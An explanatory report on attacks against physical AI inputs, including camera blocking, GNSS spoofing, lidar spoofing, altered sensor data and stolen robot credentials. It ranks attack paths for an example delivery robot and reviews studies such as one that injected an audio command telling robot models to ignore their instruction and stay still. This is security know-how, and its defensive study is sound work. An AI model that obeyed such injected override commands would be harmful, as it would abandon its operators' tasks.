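# Attacks on the inputs of physical AI: blocked cameras, false locations, altered sensor data and stolen device credentials

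## How readings reach the model and where attackers can interfere

Physical AI systems, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and some industrial controllers, use AI models to move or control things in the physical world based on sensor readings. The inference service, the software that runs the trained model on incoming data and returns an answer, may sit on the machine itself or in a data centre. The input path is everything a reading passes through between the physical scene and the model: a sensor, electronics, the device's own software and usually one or two networks. An attacker who interferes anywhere along this path can make the system act wrongly even though the model is working as intended.

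*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) argues that debate about robot security focuses too much on tricking the model. It examines the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and finds weak cryptography, leaked credentials, predictable login tokens and an unsafe Wi-Fi set-up, none of which involves the model.

### A delivery robot

The example used throughout is an invented but ordinary pavement robot that carries chilled groceries. It has a camera, wheel sensors that count turns, a motion sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and a temperature probe in the cargo box. It also has a receiver that computes position and time from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo. The robot sends its readings to a model in a data centre. The model returns a route and can also send a request to unlock the robot's lid.

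Starship says its pavement robots have 12 cameras, travel at about 4 mph, use satellite tracking, and have a lid that stays locked until the customer opens it at the destination. The customer's phone app shows an "unlock" button only within range of the robot, according to the Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*. *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15 kg prototype with much the same sensors, a small on-board computer and a connection to Amazon's cloud, which carries the command to open the package lock.

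Designers differ on where the model should run. *ANNIE* (2025) describes robots as sending most of their heavy computation to cloud servers because their own processors are too weak. Gamar and colleagues ran object detection and path planning on the robot and used the cloud for monitoring, commands and retraining. In *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024) reviewed datasheets, manuals and videos for 40 commercial indoor robots and found a link to the vendor's cloud in 30% of them. A model in the cloud has the longest input path, which makes it a good teaching case. Running the model on the robot removes the internet connection from that path but leaves the sensors as exposed as before.

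### One reading, from the cargo box to the motor

As the box warms, the electrical resistance of the temperature probe's sensing element changes, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage. An analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage and outputs a number. The robot's software converts the number to degrees, such as 4.2 °C, attaches the time and the robot's identity, and combines the reading with the latest position, wheel counts and camera frame.

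The robot then sends the bundle by radio to a mobile network or local gateway, which forwards it over the internet to a server. The server checks the robot's device credential (the password, key, certificate or token that proves a device's identity) and passes the contents to the inference service. If the cargo is warming and the customer is still 900 metres away, for example, the model returns a shorter route. Software on the robot converts the route into speed commands, and a motor controller compares the commanded speed with the wheel sensor readings and adjusts the power. A request to open the lid returns to the robot the same way but goes to a lock.

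The other sensors differ mainly in how they detect a physical signal. A camera collects charge at each pixel as light hits it, and a GNSS receiver picks up faint radio signals. After conversion, the readings from all of these sensors are numbers in a message.

Gamar and colleagues added a safeguard to the motor controller, which cuts power to the motors if it receives no valid command for 200 milliseconds. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the prototype travels about 60 cm in that time. The safeguard does not help if the planner computes commands from false readings but sends them on time and in the correct format. Choosing what the system should do when it can no longer rely on its inputs is a harder design problem.

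Industrial plants have the same chain with more layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, traces it from field sensors through local controllers and site-wide supervision to business networks. The agencies warn that adding AI can open new attack paths from the internet, and they encourage operators to push data out of the plant network so that the AI system needs no standing access into it. A delivery robot can follow that advice only partly, because it also has to accept instructions from outside.

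### Four routes onto the path

What separates one attack from another, for a defender, is mostly what the attacker has to have.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Example on the robot | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference at the sensor | Physical presence | Tape over the camera | Nothing usable |
| False or overpowering signals | A transmitter in range | Counterfeit satellite signals | A plausible falsehood, or nothing |
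| Altered data | A position on the data path | A rewritten cargo temperature | A plausible falsehood |
| Borrowed identity | A secret | Messages sent with the robot's stolen certificate | A valid message from the wrong sender |

**Physical presence.** Obstruction means stopping a sensor from measuring the scene, for example by covering or dazzling a camera. A camera covered with tape or mud still delivers frames on schedule, but each is a full grid of nearly black pixels. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), wear, calibration drift and heat can corrupt readings much as a deliberate attack does, with the same unsafe result. Someone standing next to the robot can also change what the sensor measures. If they warm the temperature probe by hand, it correctly reports its own temperature, which is no longer that of the groceries. Alshammari and colleagues list ports, touchscreens and docking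 stations among the physical entry points, and they assume the attacker has bought or rented the same model of robot to study it.

An attacker with a transmitter in range can jam, spoof or inject signals. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver gets no usable measurement. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, so a spoofed GNSS receiver computes a false position and reports it as valid. Signal injection uses sound, light or electromagnetic waves to make a sensor report something that is not there. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) describes how sound at the right pitch can make the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor resonate, and how the wires between a sensor and its converter can act as accidental antennas. *Sensor Security* (2022) stresses that the sensing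 element cannot tell a legitimate signal from a malicious one. The attacker's difficulty is range. Electromagnetic attacks can in theory reach further than sound or light, but as of the 2019 paper, researchers had publicly demonstrated signal injection only in laboratories.

An attacker on the data path changes readings after the sensor has measured them correctly. In false data injection, the attacker alters the readings so that they still look consistent with each other. For example, an attacker who changes a cargo temperature from 11 °C to 4 °C also lowers the recent readings to match. *ANNIE* identifies three places where an attacker can alter a camera image (at capture, in the robot's storage and during upload) and treats the upload as the most serious, since robots often use public Wi-Fi. Its claim that attackers can easily alter this traffic is true only if the connection lacks sound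 encryption and integrity checks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen regard secure communication between digital interfaces as a mostly solved problem. On a well-built robot, the useful positions for an attacker are therefore at the ends of the encrypted link, either in the robot's own software or in the cloud before the data reaches the model.

An attacker who has a robot's credential can use a laptop anywhere to submit readings in the robot's name or, if the credential allows it, request actions. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes a researcher who extracted the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and found that it could command other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region. He confirmed this on two machines he owned, and the manufacturer fixed the permissions in July 2026. Yarbo's robot mowers all shared one administrator password, which gave the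 security researcher Andreas Makris control of mowers worldwide, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*.

Most disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software can be exploited over a network or from nearby. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this was true of 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) in a disclosure database launched in December 2026, while only 8 required touching the hardware. The database counts product flaws, and covering a lens with tape would not be reported as one, so these figures are poor evidence that obstruction is rare.

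An attack can also combine routes. The Shark researcher needed physical access to one vacuum before he could command another remotely. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies such an attack by the first trust boundary it crosses and records the later steps separately. This rule is useful because the label identifies the earliest point at which a defence could have stopped the attack, rather than the motor where the damage appears.

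### Why an accurate model still gives the wrong answer

Let *x* be the true situation, *h(x)* the reading that sensors would produce in it without tampering, and *f* the model. The model is perfectly accurate if *f(h(x))* is the right answer for every *x*. This does not guarantee the right answer when an attacker has changed the reading.

Suppose an attacker spoofs the robot's position. The robot is 400 metres from the customer, in situation *x*, but the model receives *h(x′)*, the reading for a robot at the customer's door. It returns the right answer for *x′*, which is to unlock the lid. A more accurate model does not prevent this, and may make the attack more reliable, because the attacker can predict how the model will respond to a false reading. Liu and colleagues describe the same effect in robots that plan from a stored picture of the world, where a planner given forged facts can follow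 its instructions exactly and still produce the wrong plan.

Obstruction causes a different kind of failure, because a camera with tape over its lens produces roughly the same dark frame whatever is in front of it. From the camera alone, the model can give only one answer, which cannot be right both for an empty pavement and for a pavement with a child on it. With a stolen credential, the problem is that *f* has no term for who sent the message. The server checks the sender before the model receives the reading, and if that check is wrong, the model has no information with which to catch the mistake.

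Not every false reading causes harm, partly because robots usually combine several sensors into one estimate of the scene or of their own position, a process called sensor fusion. If the GNSS position jumps 400 metres while the wheels have rolled only two, the residual (the difference between a reading and the value expected from the other sensors) is very large. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later software stages and changes what the vehicle physically does.

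In one of Zhang and colleagues' worked cases, however, the later stages of software amplify a weak false reading even though each stage works correctly. Attackers have trouble faking an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so faking a car directly ahead often fails. A fake moving object at middle distance is more feasible. The tracking software follows it from frame to frame, the prediction software extends its path into a collision, and the planner brakes hard. Zhang and colleagues mapped these error paths qualitatively, by hand, so the maps show which paths are plausible but not how often an attack would succeed.

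### Attacks on the model itself

A large related literature covers attacks on the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, catalogues these attacks, including evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Poisoning corrupts the training data, so the model learns something its developers did not intend. An attacker with access to the stored model can also alter it directly. In both cases the model, *f*, has changed, so its output can be wrong even when the sensor readings are accurate.

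Evasion is harder to separate because it also works through the input. Someone places a pattern in the scene that causes the model to misclassify what the camera has photographed. Written instructions can work in a similar way. In Axios' *Hackers are coming for AI in the physical world*, Tomer Weingarten, who runs the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a roadside sign that means nothing to a robotaxi's passenger but steers the car's model. Axios notes that his company has a commercial interest in the threat. Liu and colleagues group adversarial patterns with sensor attacks and put readable signs in a separate category. For someone protecting an input path, a more practical test is whether a better model could have handled the attack. A better model could ignore a strange sticker or an instruction posted on a lamp post, but it could not recover a pavement that the camera never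 recorded.

The separation is incomplete. Gamar and colleagues store their robot's readings in the cloud and periodically use them to retrain its models. On a robot built this way, an undetected false reading can later become training data.

### Integrity, availability and authenticity

CISA and its partners define security by properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality matters for a robot that films the street, but integrity and availability affect its behavior more directly. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, so the probe's reading of 11 °C arrives as 11 °C. Availability means that usable readings arrive in time to act on, and both tape and jamming prevent this. The robot also needs authenticity, which NIST's *authenticity* entry defines as the property that data came from its purported source. The stolen certificate defeats authenticity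 because it makes the server accept a laptop's message as the robot's.

Engineers can protect a message's integrity, availability and authenticity and still receive a false reading. Suppose the robot is 400 metres from the customer's door, but its GNSS receiver accepts a counterfeit signal and computes a position at the door. The robot signs that position with its own key, and the encrypted link delivers it promptly and unchanged. Engineers can use cryptography to authenticate the numbers from the moment the robot's electronics produce them, but, as Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write, there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

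## Listing and ranking the possible attacks

A defender with limited time needs to know which attacks are possible and which to deal with first. To find out, the defender lists every input the system receives and every action it can take, names who could reach each input, and traces the effects of a false or missing reading until they either cause physical harm or stop mattering. The defender then ranks the paths that lead to harm.

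### Inputs, actions and people

The delivery robot has six inputs: the camera, wheel sensors, motion sensor, temperature probe, GNSS receiver and messages from the data centre. Three of its actions matter to other people: moving, stopping and unlocking its lid. That gives 18 pairs of input and action, some of which the defender can dismiss immediately. For example, a temperature reading should never unlock the lid. If the software allows it to, that is a design fault even without an attacker. Other effects are easy to miss, such as a false GNSS signal putting the wrong times on the robot's messages.

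Different people can reach different inputs. Any passer-by can touch the camera and the wheels. The temperature probe is behind a locked lid during the trip, so mainly the people who load and unload the box can reach it. An attacker with a transmitter or a stolen credential doesn't need to touch the robot.

An attacker's knowledge also matters. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who know nothing about a robot's software, hardware or surroundings from those who know all three and can choose their attack accordingly.

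### Tracing an error to a physical effect

Zhang and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph for the tracing step and used it to organise their review of 121 papers. The graph consists of a set of nodes, *V*, and a set of transitions, *T*, that join them.

Each node is an attack (such as laser pulses fired at a sensor), an error inside the system (such as detecting a car where there is none) or a physical impact (such as hard braking). Each transition has a condition that must hold before one node can lead to the next. A transition can also join several nodes, to represent cases where two sensors must both fail before the system makes a mistake.

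The conditions refer to attributes of the nodes. Four of them do most of the work.

| Attribute | Question it answers | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How well does the attacker control the error? | No control | Aimed, but with considerable uncertainty | Precise and reliable |
| Continuity | How long does the error last? | A single frame | Several frames, with gaps | Every frame |
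| Intensity | How large is the error? | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Well beyond ordinary faults |
| Distance | How near to the vehicle does the error appear? | Close enough to force an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to matter directly |

Two yes-or-no attributes record whether the victim vehicle is moving and whether the injected error changes over time.

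An error normally inherits its attributes from the error before it, unless one of a few rules changes them. If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is medium at best. If weather or other uncontrollable factors spoil its accuracy, its precision is medium at best. Object tracking can raise continuity from medium to high because it fills gaps between frames. A path leads to braking or a collision only if the vehicle is moving and the error is close to it.

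### Two ways to fake a car

The attributes explain why, in the lidar case described earlier, attackers can make a self-driving car brake more easily by faking a car at medium distance than by faking one directly ahead.

The attack that fakes a car directly ahead follows the shorter path, in which a false detection leads the planner to brake. The planner brakes only if the fake car appears close, which attackers struggle to achieve against a modern lidar, so the attack often fails at this step.

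A moving fake car at medium distance starts with medium continuity, because existing techniques can sustain it over several frames, and that is enough to enter the tracking software. Tracking raises the continuity to high, the level the prediction software requires. Prediction then changes the distance from medium to close, so the condition for braking is met even though the attacker never placed anything close to the car. Both paths also assume that the car gives lidar data more weight than camera data when it combines them.

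Zhang and colleagues tested similar chains on recorded driving data. They switched the label on a nearby vehicle between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared. In another trial, they shifted the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another car would accelerate towards it. Detection and prediction both depend on the vehicle knowing where it is, so a position error can affect much more than navigation. The researchers inserted these errors directly into the software rather than causing them with a physical attack.

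### Why attacks fail between the sensor and the road

**Precision.** Weather, lighting and sensor noise distort what an attacker sends, and attackers rarely know exactly which sensors and software the target uses. Zhang and colleagues cite one published attack that tunes false satellite signals using the victim's lidar image, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

Kim and colleagues followed published steps for spoofing the GPS position of a robotic vehicle outdoors, but this did not shift the vehicle's estimated position. The vehicle's receiver also used other satellite systems, and its motion sensors still gave the correct velocity. The attack worked only after the researchers fitted a receiver that used GPS alone and reconfigured the software to rely more on satellite data and less on the motion sensors.

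Researchers initially failed to reproduce six of 12 well-known attacks. By simulating the attacks under many conditions, they found that each needed an average of 4.4 prerequisites, many of which were missing from the original papers. When the prerequisites were met, 11 of the 12 attacks worked. If an attack needs four independent conditions and each holds 80% of the time, all four hold only about 41% of the time.

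Kim and colleagues then checked 30,059 logs from users of two popular open-source control programs and found that the conditions necessary for the attacks were present in 57.08% of real configurations on average. Half of the 12 attacks are worst-case versions that nobody has carried out physically, such as disturbing every motion sensor on a vehicle at once. The percentage is therefore better read as the share of vehicles exposed to a very capable attacker than as a success rate.

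**Continuity.** Most vehicles filter out brief errors, so an attacker often has to keep an error going. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. *SenTrojan* (2026) adds that attacks using outside signals are hard to sustain once the signal stops.

Hiding an object is especially hard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial cars commonly remember a traffic sign until they have passed it. An attacker hiding a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker faking one needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and there are *n* independent attempts, hiding works with probability *pⁿ* and faking with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.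 For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The tests used stickers that target the model rather than the sensor, but the arithmetic applies to any attack on a system with this kind of memory.

Sustained attacks on moving vehicles are nevertheless possible. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier physical lidar tests, in which the target was usually stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less and the attacker was never more than 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues built a system that could aim at a car from 110 metres away while it drove at 60 km/h. They hid objects from its lidar with at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed.

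Nearby objects are harder to fake because sensors record them in more detail. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replayed an existing lidar spoofing attack against Baidu's Apollo driving software and never produced a false obstacle. A real car about 7 metres away returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than their false signal did.

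This finding holds better for adding objects than for removing them. Sato and colleagues could inject more than 1,000 false points into the view of a car travelling at 60 km/h. This kind of injection does not work against newer lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses, but their removal attacks worked on recent sensors too. In a full test, a vehicle running the Autoware driving software failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car.

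**Oversimplified test systems.** Researchers often join a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues compared such set-ups with Apollo. Earlier researchers had attacked a prediction model that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also makes no prediction for objects that are barely moving, so a published attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would fail.

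An attack can fool a detector most of the time and still not change how the vehicle drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stickers that hide stop signs from a camera. The best sticker fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, yet no car in their driving simulator ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The stickers worked best from far away, and the car still recognised the sign before it had to start braking. When the researchers redesigned the attack around the car's braking distance, the violation rate rose by about 70%. An attack that fails against a vehicle may therefore succeed once the attacker designs it for the whole vehicle.

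Most attacks also failed on real cars in Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car model, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers on these attacks had reported an average of 51.6%. But the attacks that did work succeeded every time against one function of one commercial system, so the low average understates the risk to the owner of that car.

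Some errors matter only in certain scenarios. Hiding a stop sign has an obvious consequence, but researchers have studied other signs much less. Delaying a car's perception causes a collision only at certain relative speeds, and a false prediction matters only in situations such as a lane change.

Surroundings also affect whether the attack works. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) note in *D-SLAMSpoof* that attacks on lidar-based positioning often fail in cities and indoors, where there are many features to match. Their own attack works much better there, so defenders can't count on a busy street as permanent protection.

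### What the graph leaves out

Two experts separately build each graph by hand, then settle their differences. Fifteen outside experts each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, and on each measure of correctness, at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct. Only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty, which is a weakness for ranking because ranking requires some idea of how often each path succeeds. Kim and colleagues' method of checking prerequisites against real configurations provides part of this information.

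The graph also covers only standard modular vehicles, which have separate software for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues exclude vehicles in which one large model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. If the delivery robot uses such a model, its designers have no intermediate steps to inspect and must test the whole system from input to movement.

The method also excludes network attacks, so it leaves out two of the four routes to the delivery robot. A defender can add them as extra attack nodes. Someone who rewrites readings in the robot's software or in the cloud chooses the exact numbers and can repeat them in every message, so precision and continuity start high. The attacker can also make a false object appear as close as they like. Because these attacks avoid the obstacles that stop most sensor attacks, almost all of the difficulty is in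 getting access.

### Laboratory attacks and recorded incidents

Most published research concerns attacks that take skill. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. In 41 of them, the attacker manipulated raw sensor input. Only 15 included real-world tests, which need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive cars.

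Most publicly known incidents are cruder. Protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and some drivers carry cheap jammers to hide from vehicle trackers. Satellite spoofing is the main exception, since ships and aircraft near conflict zones have repeatedly received false positions.

One explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. A thief who wants the groceries can open the lid with a crowbar and has little reason to build a laser that tracks a moving lidar. Kim and colleagues' difficulties support this view, because even specialists working from the original papers could not get half of the attacks to work at first.

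Reporting must also explain some of the difference. Tape on a lens or a cone on a bonnet stays in place, but a false signal leaves nothing behind when the transmitter is switched off. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that sensor attacks often look like environmental disturbances. An operator who sees a robot swerve once may therefore record a sensor fault. Khan and colleagues cite 617 self-driving car crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that figure includes crashes from any cause, so it does not show how many involved attacks.

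Developers may not be looking for these attacks either. Kim and colleagues searched the code repositories and forums of three open-source control programs and found developers discussing only one kind of sensor attack, GNSS jamming. When they reported the other attacks, some developers replied that better hardware and settings would stop them, and some said hardware designers were responsible for the problem.

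When the goal is theft or disruption, attackers' choices probably explain most of the pattern, since crude methods already achieve both. The record is much weaker evidence about attacks meant to look like accidents. It justifies ranking easy attacks first, but not leaving difficult ones off the list.

### A ranking for the delivery robot

A simple way to combine these judgements is to grade each path from 1 to 3 for harm and for ease, then multiply the grades. For harm, 3 means injury or theft from many robots, 2 means one lost order or a damaged robot, and 1 means delay. For ease, 3 means anyone could do it, 2 means it takes equipment or skill that a determined person could obtain, and 1 means it depends on access or conditions that are hard to arrange. If paths have equal scores, the one with fewer conditions comes first. The scores only rank the paths, so a score of 6 does not mean twice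 the danger of a score of 3.

The grades below are judgements about the example robot before its designers add any defences beyond those already described.

| Rank | Path | Harm × ease | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone covers the camera and the robot keeps moving | 3 × 3 = 9 | Any passer-by can do it, and the robot could hit someone |
| 2 | Someone uses stolen credentials to request unlocking | 3 × 2 = 6 | The attacker can be anywhere, and one weakness may expose many robots |
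| 3 | A false satellite position opens the lid early | 2 × 2 = 4 | The attacker needs a transmitter nearby, but the error can be brief and fairly imprecise |
| 4 | Someone alters readings in the robot's software or the cloud | 3 × 1 = 3 | The attacker controls every value, but must first break in |
| 5 | Jamming leaves the robot without a satellite position | 1 × 2 = 2 | The equipment is simple, and the usual result is a late delivery |
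| 6 | Someone warms the temperature probe | 2 × 1 = 2 | Good food may go to waste, but the probe is behind a locked lid |
| 7 | Sound disturbs the motion sensor | 2 × 1 = 2 | The attacker must be close and well aligned, and other sensors may correct the error |

The false position ranks above several attacks that look easier, because the lid opens if the robot's estimated position is near the right door for even a moment. To steer a car out of its lane, an attacker would have to create an accurate position error and sustain it.

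The ranking also depends on the route. If the robot stops wherever it loses its position, jamming causes a delay on a pavement but could leave the robot in front of traffic on a crossing. On a route that crosses roads, the harm grade for jamming rises from 1 to 3 and its score from 2 to 6, which equals the score for stolen credentials.

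## Checking that cameras can see

Covering the camera came first in the ranking for the delivery robot. An attacker can also use dirt, light, sound or radio waves to keep a model from getting a usable image. Each affects the image differently, so a check that detects tape over the lens can miss a laser.

### Ways to spoil the picture

An opaque cover produces a nearly uniform frame, usually dark, with almost no edges. The attacker has to reach the lens or hold something in front of it, and do the same to every other camera that shares the view. This takes seconds on the example robot, which has one camera, and longer on a Starship robot with 12. A turned camera produces a sharp, well-exposed picture of the wrong place, such as the sky. Turning it requires forcing or loosening the mount, so this mostly affects cameras on poles and walls.

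Mud and dust leave soft, dark patches because anything on the lens is too close to be in focus. Thick paint blocks the view completely. Both stay after the attacker leaves, but light soiling may leave enough of the picture for the model to use, and somebody can usually wipe it off. Soiling also happens without an attacker. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) lists dust and growing foliage among the natural causes of a blocked view, and strong wind as a cause of a moved view.

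Strong light drives pixels to their maximum value, which produces a white patch or washes out the whole frame. The attacker needs a clear line to the lens and has to keep the beam on it, which is difficult if the robot is moving. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a laser that switches on and off quickly reaches only some of the rows and leaves coloured stripes. A projector can cast a false picture onto the scene or the lens, but bright daylight weakens the picture because a projector can only add light.

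People can't see infrared light, but camera chips respond to it and show it as a pale or purplish glare. Many colour cameras have a filter that blocks infrared by day and moves aside at night, so an infrared attack is most plausible against a camera in night mode. The evidence for such an attack is thin. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals, but only in a digital simulation.

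Sound can blur the image from a camera with electronic stabilisation. These cameras measure shaking with a motion sensor and shift the picture to compensate. Ultrasound can make the sensor register false movement, and the camera then blurs a steady picture by compensating for it. The attacker needs a suitable sound source close to the camera, and the attack does not work on cameras without stabilisation.

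Electromagnetic interference can disrupt the connection that carries the image from the camera chip to the processor. If some lines of the image go missing, the processor decodes the colours of later lines wrongly and purple stripes appear. If the interference corrupts the record of where a frame starts and ends, parts of different frames get joined. The attack requires a transmitter near the camera, and shielding or a short cable makes it harder.

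### The campaign against Flock cameras

People across the United States blocked and destroyed cameras made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, for much of 2026. The cameras photograph the number plates of passing vehicles, and police can search the results to see where a car has been. Opponents object to mass surveillance, especially the use of this data for immigration enforcement. The cameras don't move or control anything, so they are not quite Physical AI, but the campaign shows how people try to stop AI cameras from working.

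The number of Flock cameras is uncertain. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) gives Flock's figure of more than 120,000, about 110,000 on a map made by volunteers, and as many as 175,000 on a private researcher's list. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports vandalism in at least 36 states. People have sawn cameras down, stolen them, shot at them, and covered them in paint and stickers. *Houston sees spike in Flock camera vandalism* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that vandals in Houston had damaged 74 police cameras by 28 August, 36 of them in the previous month. The vandalism figures don't separate obstruction from destruction, so they don't show how many people only covered a lens.

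The gentlest way to block a camera is to hold a sign in front of it. Anderson describes a man in Minnesota who tapes a sign to a roof rake to reach a camera about 12 feet up. He blocks it for 20 to 30 minutes, a couple of times a week. A 77-year-old in Florida does the same from a lawn chair, using a pole from his swimming pool. Authorities there say he isn't breaking the law because he doesn't touch the camera, according to WFTV's *Florida Flock camera protester goes viral by blocking license plate readers* (2026).

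The equipment for this costs almost nothing, but the protester's time limits how long a camera stays blocked. Two half-hour sessions a week block one camera about 0.6% of the time. The Florida man told WUSF that the heat wears him out quickly (*'Don't be following me'*, 2026). Sawing a camera down disables it until someone replaces it, but risks a criminal charge.

Destruction also costs the owner more. Flock charges customers without a protection plan $350 to $800 to replace a camera, according to ABC13 Houston, so replacing all 74 Houston cameras would cost roughly $26,000 to $59,000. A new pole can add $500 to $2,000 under one Texas county's contract, according to Jalopnik's *Who's Responsible When Flock Cameras Get Damaged?*.

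A bag or a piece of tape is cheap and keeps blocking a camera after the person who put it there has left. Some cities have bagged their own cameras. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers in Dayton, Ohio, put black rubbish bags over all 72 of the city's fixed cameras. The city said that the cameras were already inactive and that the bags were there to reassure residents. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports instead that the police were unsure whether the cameras were still active. Evanston, Illinois, had bagged its cameras in 2025. A bag triggers the same alarm whoever put it there, so an operator needs a record of authorised work to tell whether the city covered the camera itself.

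The campaign also showed that police can be slow to notice when cameras stop working. Flock Safety (2019) tells customers that automated alerts show when a camera needs attention. But in Winona, Minnesota, police learned that thieves had taken all eight of the city's cameras after a patrol officer noticed a pole lying in the weeds. Walsh reports in *Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism* that none of the cameras had recorded any activity for 24 hours. A system can detect that a camera has stopped sending pictures without analyzing any images, but the alert has to reach someone who will act on it.

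### Laser, sound and radio attacks on a robot arm

Most evidence about the more technical attacks comes from laboratories. Researchers published the ultrasonic blur attack in 2021, the laser stripe attack in 2022 and the electromagnetic truncation attack in 2023. Such studies usually tested a sensor or a single recognition model, but *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whole robots. It used six camera attacks and two microphone attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. The attacker in the study can send physical signals but knows nothing about the model.

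Lu and colleagues first reproduced the attacks in software. For the laser and projector, they recorded the patterns that real equipment produced in a camera and blended them into the simulator's images. The laser pattern made up 10% of the image at the weakest setting and 90% at the strongest. They based the stripes, truncated frames and blur on descriptions in earlier papers. To truncate a frame, the software deleted a band of rows and repeated the bottom of the image to fill the gap.

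One microphone attack drowned out the instruction with ultrasonic noise, which the simulator represented as an empty instruction. The other added a command to ignore the original instruction and stay still.

They then ran four models through four groups of simulated tasks, which varied the objects, their arrangement, the goal and the length of the task. Finally, they used settings chosen in the simulator to attack a real robot arm that had to pick up and place blocks.

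The table shows how often each model still completed its task. The percentage is the average over the four simulated groups, with camera attacks at the strongest setting. The fraction is the result on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
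| Light projection | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
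| Added command | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

In the simulator, OpenVLA did far worse than the other models. Even the weakest blur cut its success rate to between 2% and 11%, depending on the task group. Lu and colleagues attribute the other models' resilience partly to their use of several cameras. Average success rates obscure large differences between task groups, however. Under the strongest blur, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 91% of the tasks that varied the arrangement of objects but only 10% of the long ones.

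Lu and colleagues say that the simulated and physical results agree closely, but their table shows that the real arm did much worse, especially with the two pi0 models. With the strongest light projection, pi0-fast succeeded 84% of the time in the simulator. On the real arm, it succeeded in all ten trials without an attack and in none of the ten under attack. Ten trials is a small number, but the highest true success rate compatible with ten failures is about 26%, still far below 84%.

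The tasks also differed, and the models had only an hour of demonstrations from the real arm. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pi0 models may have memorised which actions go with which scenes and instructions. If so, memorisation could have let them complete the simulator's familiar tasks but helped much less on the arm. A good simulator score is therefore not reliable evidence that a robot will withstand the physical attack.

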